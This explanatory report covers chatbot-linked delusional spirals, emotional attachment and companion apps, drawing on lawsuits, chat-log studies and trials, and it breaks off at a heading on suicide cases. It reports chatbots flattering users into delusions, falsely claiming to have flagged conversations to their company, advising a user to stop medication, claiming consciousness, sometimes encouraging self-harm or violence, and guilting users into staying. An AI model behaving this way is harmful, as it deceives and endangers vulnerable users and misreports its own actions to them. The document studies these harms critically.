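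Nielsen and Osler start from the idea that people experience the world as shared with others. A man sitting at a café table takes it for granted that the waiter sees the same table. Other people help to sustain this sense because they have their own views and sometimes contradict or correct his. A chatbot can make him feel that someone else sees the world as he does, but it has no independent view from which to correct him. This makes little difference to most users, because the chatbot is only one of many sources they hear from. They expect more serious effects in people who are isolated or already unwell.

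Suppose a man spends months talking to a chatbot about coincidences in his life. He has no definite theory about them, and if asked whether they were messages, he would say he didn't know. But number plates and overheard remarks now seem significant to him, and he finds it odd that his wife doesn't notice them. A questionnaire about his beliefs might show nothing wrong.

Nielsen and Osler think some people who drift this way could feel a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the world around them. Others might not notice any change, because the chatbot's company would hide how isolated they had become. Existential drift is not necessarily an illness, and something similar happens in cults and conspiracy groups, although their members at least have one another. The drift may contribute to psychosis, in which a person can no longer step back from their own perspective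 and see how it looks to others, but Nielsen and Osler think other predispositions would probably have to be present too.

They acknowledge that the idea is speculative, and they offer no new data. It is also hard to test, because people may be unable to report a change they haven't noticed. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues fits the suggestion that a chatbot can affect someone's relations with others without changing their beliefs, but it found only a slight drop in social satisfaction, a much smaller change than an altered sense of reality.

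A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that a sense of significance is just another belief, to which a model could assign a probability. The disagreement matters because the two accounts suggest different kinds of help. If the problem is a false belief built on selected evidence, showing the person the missing evidence should weaken that belief. If the person's whole sense of reality has shifted, they may dismiss the evidence as part of the illusion, and regular contact with people they trust may help more than argument.

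## What happens in conversations that become delusional?

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He kept the transcript, so outsiders can follow his entire delusional spiral (a long exchange in which user and chatbot take turns strengthening a false belief). Hill and Freedman (2025) reconstructed the spiral for The New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*.

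### Allan Brooks

According to *Man vs. Machine*, a Toronto Life profile by Milton (2026), Brooks was on the couch on 6 May with his eight-year-old son, who had shown him a video about the digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. Later in the conversation, he told ChatGPT that the usual ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

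The remark was vague, and a good teacher would have asked what he meant. Instead, Brooks and the chatbot built a theory on it, in which numbers "emerge" over time rather than being static. Futurism reports that they couldn't call it "temporal math" because a similar name was already in use, so he asked ChatGPT to help him find another. They settled on "chronoarithmics", and the chatbot asked if he was ready to set out its core principles. The name and list of principles made the idea look like an established theory, but neither was evidence for it.

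Brooks had used ChatGPT for years as what he considered an enhanced search engine, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the newspaper's reconstruction. Now he was starting to use it as a collaborator. His friends had long joked that he would get rich and have a British butler named Lawrence, so five days into the conversation he gave the chatbot that name. Lawrence told him the theory could have valuable applications. This appealed to Brooks, who had started his own recruiting business but had to dissolve it during his divorce.

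The formula's supposed applications grew to include levitation and breaking encryption. If it could break encryption, banks and governments were in danger, so Brooks felt he had to warn them. He contacted cybersecurity agencies, but hardly anyone replied. ChatGPT suggested that a security agency was probably watching him, and he became convinced that he was under surveillance. Each step made some sense if the one before it was true. His health, work and family life suffered.

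Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked the chatbot for its honest opinion more than 50 times. Once, when he asked if he sounded crazy or delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He also asked whether it was just hyping him up, according to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. These were sensible questions, but like Bowen Wan, he asked the chatbot whose answers he doubted.

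Brooks finally described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him the theory was almost certainly not real. When he confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that none of it was real. Gemini was not necessarily the better judge, because when Hill and Freedman later had Gemini and Claude take over the original conversation at several points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini probably answered Brooks differently because he had started a new conversation, which did not contain three weeks of praise.

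Brooks is now suing OpenAI. He alleges that its product caused his delusions and destroyed his reputation, Milton reports. When he and six other plaintiffs filed their cases in November 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing them and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

### Steven Adler's reading of the transcript

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript and published an analysis of it, which Zeff (2025) describes in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. The conversation was more than a million words long (Fortune, 2025). Adler applied automated classifiers developed by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

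Adler also found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, though it had no means of doing so, according to Nolan (2025) in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article for Fortune's Chinese edition. A promise to pass a complaint to the right team is a likely reply in a customer-service conversation, and an LLM can write that promise whether or not the complaint will be passed on. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, reports that even Adler, who had worked on these systems, began to doubt his own expertise when he read the messages.

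The false reports are more serious than the flattery in one respect, because Brooks was trying to reach a human who could check what was going on, and the chatbot gave him the impression that he had succeeded.

### Eugene Torres

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. According to a June 2025 New York Times report, the chatbot told him that he was one of a few souls placed inside false systems to wake them up. It also advised him to stop taking his prescribed medicines and see less of other people. When he asked whether he would survive something that would certainly have killed him if he believed strongly enough that he would, ChatGPT assured him that he would survive.

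An expert could test the claims in Brooks's theory, but Torres's belief that the world is a simulation was harder to test, because any evidence against it could be part of the simulation.

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* says that Torres's delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions. According to the newspaper, however, when Torres accused ChatGPT of lying, it said that it had manipulated him and others, and he believed it. By the time the newspaper's report appeared, he thought he was in contact with a sentient AI whose morality he had to protect. Chatbots generate confessions to fit the conversation, as they do other replies, so a confession can lead to a new false belief as easily as to the truth.

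### Nineteen people's chat logs

Brooks's and Torres's stories became known because they were striking, so we can't tell from them which of these details are typical. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, and others had told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, although half had 14 or fewer. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

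The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing one kind of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user describing loneliness. There were too many messages to read by hand, so they had an LLM score each one from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code, usually with the three messages before it as context. A message counted as fitting the code if it scored above a cut-off.

To check the LLM's work, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, half flagged by the LLM and half chosen at random. Three people judged each message without seeing the LLM's label. The LLM's labels matched the majority's judgment 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a score on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.566. The kappa among the three people was only slightly higher, at 0.613, because many messages were ambiguous.

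The table gives average rates across the 19 people, counting each person equally regardless of how much they wrote. Label quality varied greatly between codes. The last column shows how many of the messages flagged in the check were accepted by a majority of the human judges.

| Kind of message | Average rate | Flags that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or conversation grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
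| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies feelings or consciousness | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 11 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figures for claimed consciousness and romance are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the LLM probably overcounted grand significance. Human judges often disagreed with one another about that code, perhaps because it is hard to tell when praise becomes grandiose. In one clear example, a chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

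The study's best-known figure is that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The first version of the paper also gave a figure above 80%, but the current version and the researchers' summary both give "more than 70%". A message counted as sycophantic if it had at least one of several markers, including ordinary encouragement and summarising what the user had said. A chatbot could do both without agreeing to anything false, so the measure is broader than what most people mean by sycophancy.

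Similarly, more than 45% of all messages were found to show "signs of delusions," but that category includes any serious talk of AI awakening or other metaphysical themes. The figure does not mean that nearly half of the messages stated a delusion.

Mehta and colleagues, who studied largely the same logs, found that 28.6% of all chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of user messages, when they pooled all the messages instead of averaging across people. In their statistical model, a delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it exceeded the user's effect after about two turns. This suggests that users tended to introduce sharp increases in delusional talk, while chatbots helped to keep it going.

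### Love and long conversations

Fifteen of the 19 people expressed romantic interest in the chatbot in at least five messages. After such a message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within its next few replies, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Moore and colleagues also found that after a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, as they did after other messages at the same relative point.

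Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to turn to romance. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night has more time to become affectionate than someone who asks it to check a letter. The logs can't separate these explanations, because nobody randomly assigned users to affectionate or reserved chatbots.

The study also had no comparison group. All 19 people had come forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and some long conversations with happy, healthy users may contain just as much praise. The study describes what happened in these cases, but it can't show how common such cases are or which kinds of message make a conversation go wrong.

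Most of these conversations were with a model that OpenAI has since replaced. To test newer ones, *DelusionEval* (2026) gives chatbots 677 conversation histories, with 12,591 turns in all, from the logs of 18 people and checks their continuations for 16 of the coded behaviours. Contemporary models still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals. The test avoids the problem of short, artificial prompts, but it shows only what a chatbot would write, not how a person would respond.

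### Replies to people in crisis

Moore and colleagues read every message that the LLM had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm, and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence towards others. They counted how often particular kinds of reply appeared within the next three messages. More than one kind could appear, so the percentages below don't add up to 100%.

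| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm (for self-harm, including a referral to outside help) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper also says at one point that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. That is probably a mistake, since they discouraged it in 16.7% and the researchers' summary gives 33.3% for encouragement. Acknowledging someone's feelings can be a good response, as long as it doesn't endorse what they plan to do.

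These percentages are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The researchers read all the users' messages in this analysis but relied on the LLM to classify the chatbots' replies. When people checked ten replies that the LLM had flagged as facilitating violence, they agreed with only three of the flags. The rate was the same for replies flagged as facilitating self-harm and for those flagged as discouraging violence. Also, only three of the 19 users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones.

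The safest conclusion is that the chatbots' replies were inconsistent and sometimes dangerous. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

### The supposed breakthrough

About half of the 19 logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory. Building on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, one person came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality and developed a "Stillness Wave Theory" with the chatbot. A third thought they had found a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein.

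*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who had been through a spiral. They often began by using a chatbot for practical tasks, such as creative work, then moved on to intensive collaboration or emotional support. A recurring pattern was building a complex project or theory with a chatbot that praised it. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority, and some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents.

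Forums now regularly receive posts from people who believe they have made such discoveries. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post by the pseudonymous eggsyntax on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, addresses these people. It argues that far more people have fooled themselves than have made a real discovery, so even someone who feels confident should check. It recommends asking a different model for a critical assessment in a new conversation.

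A flattering chatbot's praise is almost worthless as a check on whether a breakthrough is real. Suppose that one in 1,000 supposed breakthroughs is real, and that the chatbot praises every real one and 95% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it would praise the real one and about 949 false ones, so its praise would barely change the odds. Now suppose that an outside test passes every real idea but only 1% of the false ones. About ten false ideas would pass along with the real one, so an idea that passed would have a 9% chance of being real. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise that chance to 91%.

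By 2026, AI systems were producing some new mathematics, so people can no longer dismiss a result just because a chatbot helped produce it. Unlike a false result, a real one survives checks that don't depend on the chatbot's opinion. Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Someone still has to make sure that the statement the program verified is the one the author claims to have proved.

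Other claims are easier to test. To check whether Brooks could break encryption, a stranger could have encrypted a message and asked him to read it. The stranger would have had to run the test, because a chatbot can describe a successful experiment that never took place. Asking another chatbot, as Brooks did, is a useful first step, but a model told to be harsh may find fault even with a good idea.

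### The "awakened" AI

The other common pursuit begins when a person believes that a chatbot is conscious and that they have woken it up. This theme also appeared in about half of the 19 logs. One user was writing a screenplay and grew attached to a recurring character that the chatbot played. Another was writing stories about cosmology and eventually identified the chatbot with a mystical being in them. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Jared Moore said that some users think "they've found a uniquely conscious chatbot".

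People who believe this often worry that the company will erase their companion, so some develop rituals to preserve it. One user asked a chatbot for a message that would keep its personality intact and pasted the result into one conversation after another. Each time, the message gave the chatbot a description of the character to play, but the chatbot called its behaviour emergent and credited the user with building a scaffold for a symbolic consciousness.

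*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a LessWrong post by Justis Mills, explains why chatbots claim to be conscious. If someone asks whether there is a hidden self behind the polite answers, "yes" is a fitting continuation, as it would be in a science-fiction story. Whether any AI could be conscious is an open question, but that answer is poor evidence, because the model would probably write something similar even if it were not conscious.

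A belief in an awakened AI can also be hard to correct in a way that a mathematical claim is not. One of the 19 users showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on its sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress.

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), also on LessWrong, describes how these characters can spread. She collected online posts in which people shared manifestos from their "awakened" chatbots and prompts that could produce a similar character in someone else's chatbot. She compares the characters to parasites because they use people's time and effort to reproduce. The comparison doesn't require the characters to want anything, since a prompt spreads whenever it leads people to repost it. However, her evidence comes from people who chose to post in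 public, and some may have been playing a game or enjoying a harmless hobby.

### What people lost

The largest collection of personal accounts comes from the Human Line Project's online form. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. The affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote 90. The median age was 35, and about two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

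Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the reports clearly described delusions. Among these, 46% involved a belief that the AI was conscious and 16% involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones (57% and 34%). Raters found that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 49% of the delusional cases, but many reports were too brief for them to judge whether it had.

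Of the 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Hospital admission and financial loss were also common. Four reports described a death by suicide, and five described harm to other people. A third of the people had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, including 6% with a psychotic disorder, though relatives may not have known about or mentioned every diagnosis.

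Relatives and friends reported isolation at a rate 54 percentage points higher than the affected people did. People in a delusional state may not notice that they have withdrawn, or relatives may be more likely to write in when a case is severe. The form for relatives also included a direct question about isolation, which prompted them to consider it.

Nobody verified the reports, and people fill in such a form after a bad experience. The study therefore can't show how common these losses are among chatbot users or whether chatbots caused them. Étienne Brisson, the head of the Human Line Project, co-wrote the study, but the researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis independently. Two of those researchers have received OpenAI funding for other work.

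Most of the people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. This period overlaps with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o and its introduction of memory across chats, both in April. But more people were also using chatbots by then, and journalists were beginning to publicise the problem, which may have prompted people to come forward about recent events.

### How people came out of it

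Some spirals ended when the person found a new source of information, though rarely by arguing with the same chatbot. Brooks took his theory to Gemini. A man named James was trying to rescue what he believed was a trapped AI when he read Brooks's story in The New York Times, according to Michigan Public (2026). A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." Learning that a stranger had been through much the same conversation made it hard for him to believe his own was unique, without anyone having to persuade him that AI consciousness is impossible.

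A friend's direct arguments may be less effective. A man named David told 404 Media that his friend Michael spoke of what ChatGPT had told him as if it were obvious, and that talking to Michael was like talking to a cult member.

Recognising the truth can itself be dangerous. Brooks called it the most traumatic thing in his life. He felt deeply ashamed, had suicidal thoughts, and has since gone into therapy. He also helped connect other members of the Human Line Project with Moore and colleagues. Support groups can offer the company of people who once believed similar things and have stopped, which a doctor usually can't. No study in this group has tested whether that speeds up recovery.

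Only eight of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mentioned recovery, while 30 described ongoing symptoms. Most gave no clear information about either, and the form collected no follow-up data, so the true recovery rate could be much higher than 4%. Morrin and colleagues' raters also often disagreed about whether a report described a recovery.

Attachment to a chatbot can outlast the false belief. One of the 19 people in the study of chat logs told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, but kept talking to it, saying that a true friend wouldn't walk away after one fight.

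## Why do people grow attached to chatbots?

People grow attached to chatbots, even when they know they are talking to a program, mainly because they can confide in one at any hour and get an immediate, kind reply without having to give much in return.

### How attachment forms

Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter and mentions that he is dreading another weekend alone. The reply is sympathetic and includes a question about what his weekends used to be like, so he writes about his divorce. A colleague might have changed the subject or repeated the story at lunch, but the chatbot does neither, and the next evening he tells it more. The replies fit him better as the transcript grows, and after a month the transcript contains things about him that nobody else in the city knows.

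Human friends are sometimes busy or tired, they disagree, and they have bad weeks of their own. With the chatbot, the man never has to listen to someone else's problems or risk hearing that he was partly to blame for the divorce.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains people's bonds with companion chatbots through attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe infants and their carers. An attached person tries to stay close to the other, suffers when separated, turns to the other for comfort, and feels secure enough to go out and do things. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four signs, though he considers the evidence for the last one tentative. Like a pet, a companion chatbot is available and doesn't judge, but it can also discuss a bad day, even when friends are asleep.

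He adds that people become attached by giving care. If a chatbot writes that it gets lonely, closing the app can feel like neglect. He offers this as a hypothesis, and it has had little direct testing so far.

Some people seem more open to attachment than others. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who did reported greater effects on their relationships, for better or worse. These links are correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign how much people wanted company.

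### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika and Character.AI sell companionship, but some people, like Bowen Wan, use ChatGPT, a general assistant, as a companion. Using a general assistant this way seems to be more common than using a companion app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of that third, 68% used general-purpose chatbots for this and 5% used an app built for companionship.

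People may form stronger bonds with companion apps than with general-purpose chatbots. According to research that De Freitas co-wrote and summarises, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. People who want a close bond are more likely to download Replika, so the app itself may not fully explain the difference.

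### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The best-known experiment on emotional effects is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to one of three tasks: personal conversations (for example, about a treasured memory), practical ones (such as how to budget), or conversations on any topic the person liked. This made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (signs of compulsive or unhealthy use).

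In the current version of the paper, the assigned voice and task had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* states that the study can't establish causation for such personal factors.

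Earlier accounts reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the analyses behind them adjusted for how long each person spent with the chatbot. This adjustment can mislead because a pleasant voice may itself keep people talking. If it does, comparing only people with equal hours undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every group used it. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised less, but both changes might have happened without it.

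### A small group of heavy users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) looked for emotional use outside the laboratory. The team, led by OpenAI staff, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection, loneliness and pet names, so no employee had to read them.

Among about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. The signs became more frequent over time in a small group, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives was the cause. Only a minority of the 4,076 survey respondents called ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users.

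In the trial, too, the heaviest users showed the clearest falls in socialising and rises in dependence.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, a team from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), randomised the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, which included humour, claimed feelings and interest in the user. They could then strengthen or reverse it:

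new internal state = old internal state + λ × v

Here v is the direction and λ is the strength. At λ = 1 the model was very warm and personal, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. Each participant in the British survey talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers distinguished liking an experience from wanting more of it. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. When the study finished, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye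 to their chatbot.

The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more after each chat, but after a month their users had no better emotional and social health than users of the cold versions. People assigned to emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those assigned to politics.

The researchers classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warm chatbots produced about 4 more such cases per 100 people than cold ones. Warm chatbots discussing emotional topics produced about 9 more per 100 than cold chatbots discussing politics. The classification is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, and some people would fit the pattern by chance.

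Attachment peaked at a setting of about λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. A company that wanted to keep people attached to its chatbot would therefore do better with moderate friendliness than with constant declarations of love. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of 0.28.

### Answering a goodbye

Some companion apps discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges, and then said it was leaving.

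Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure or a hook to prolong the conversation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently do without them.

The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended these replies. On some of the apps, users create the characters, and an LLM playing a possessive boyfriend may write a possessive goodbye without any instruction to keep customers online. But the companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they have little reason to remove such replies.

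To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person one of six replies, and everyone was free to leave after reading it.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
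| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as up to 14 times more engagement, but even the most effective reply kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages after each of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

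These participants had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in it for a year may find the same plea much harder to refuse, though this experiment didn't test that. In another experiment, manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so companies that use this tactic may lose customers.

### Losing GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users mourned the old model. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." The user had named the chatbot Hugh and regretted not being able to say goodbye. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and said they had cried all morning. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced that it would withdraw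 the model in February 2026. Users who campaigned under #keep4o described it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

This was the kind of separation distress that attachment theory predicts, and it occurred with a general assistant. Replika's users had earlier mourned in much the same way when the company removed erotic role-play, and De Freitas reports that their posts showed more sadness than those about GPT-5. In another study he describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a beloved pet.

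Online posts can't show how many of GPT-4o's users felt this way, because people who join a campaign are unlikely to be typical. Many of the campaign's posts were also about other things. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 of them by theme. About 15% described experiences with the model, 9% discussed what made it distinctive, and 11% concerned the campaign itself. Others objected to how OpenAI had handled the change. Someone might also sign a petition because they preferred GPT-4o's prose, without having relied on it as a confidant.

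Grief shows that people were attached, but not that the attachment was bad for them, since people also grieve for things that did them good. It also shows that they were vulnerable, because a company could change or remove their companion with a software update.

### Comfort now, loneliness later

Chatbots can relieve loneliness. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. This was mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred through a week of daily use but didn't build from one session to the next.

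De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which students who had a wellbeing chatbot felt better, and more connected to their university, than students who didn't. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. A survey can't verify these reports, but it would be wrong to dismiss them. Human company may still work better. In another trial he describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the peers had first met briefly in person.

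A chatbot can comfort someone in the short term and harm them in the long term. Suppose a retired man's loneliness is 8 out of 10 most evenings, and an hour with a chatbot lowers it to 5. Because the evenings are now bearable, he stops going to his weekly card game. Six months later, his loneliness starts at 9 and the chatbot lowers it to 6. An experiment that measured his loneliness before and after each chat would still record a three-point benefit, even though he has become lonelier overall. Chatbots can also reduce loneliness in the long term, for example if a shy person rehearses a conversation with one and then has it with a neighbour.

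The best evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person and worked about as much as before. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the break, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

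These effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. The break also didn't significantly improve their general wellbeing. But 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so ChatGPT can apparently replace human company even for people who aren't attached to it. Some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

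Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first were more likely to use it for companionship later. Those most engaged with it at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing, but the links were weak. The second survey measured engagement, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so people may also have become unhappy first, withdrawn from their friends, and then turned to the app.

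### Is it addiction?

Researchers often judge behavioural addictions, such as compulsive gambling, by six features. The activity dominates the person's life, changes their mood, and has to increase to keep having the same effect. Stopping causes distress, the activity damages work or relationships, and attempts to quit fail. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) applies these features to teenagers' use of AI companion chatbots.

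Some of these features are too broad to identify a problem on their own. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which looks for the six features in posts about AI companions, counts seeking comfort from a companion as a sign of mood change. Phoning a sister for comfort after a bad day would meet the same definition. Distress at separation is also normal in any close relationship. Damage to a person's life and repeated failure to stop are much stronger signs of a problem.

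*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, and that critics see too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives. It proposes three types, based on whether people are absorbed in role-play, in a companion, or in an endless search for answers.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues supports only part of the comparison with addiction. People came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in drug addiction. But a stronger dose usually deepens an addiction, whereas the warmest chatbot put people off. The researchers found no benefit to health, but no clear harm either, and they suggest that for most people chatbot use is more like a habit that crowds out healthier activities.

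"Emotional dependence" is therefore the safer general term. "Addiction" may fit someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop using a chatbot and has lost a job or a marriage because of that use. The losses reported to the Human Line Project can't be attributed to compulsive use alone, because many of the people affected had delusions.

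## What happened in the cases that ended in suicide?

In the best-documented cases, a person confided in a chatbot for months. The chatbot sometimes discouraged suicide, but the families say it also encouraged the person or helped them prepare. Most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits, so many of the details are allegations. Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland. The directory Find A Helpline lists services elsewhere.

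The first case to attract wide attention was in Belgium in 2023, when a widow told the newspaper La Libre that her husband had died after six weeks of intense conversations about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza on the app Chai. (It had no connection with Weizenbaum's program.)

### Sewell Setzer

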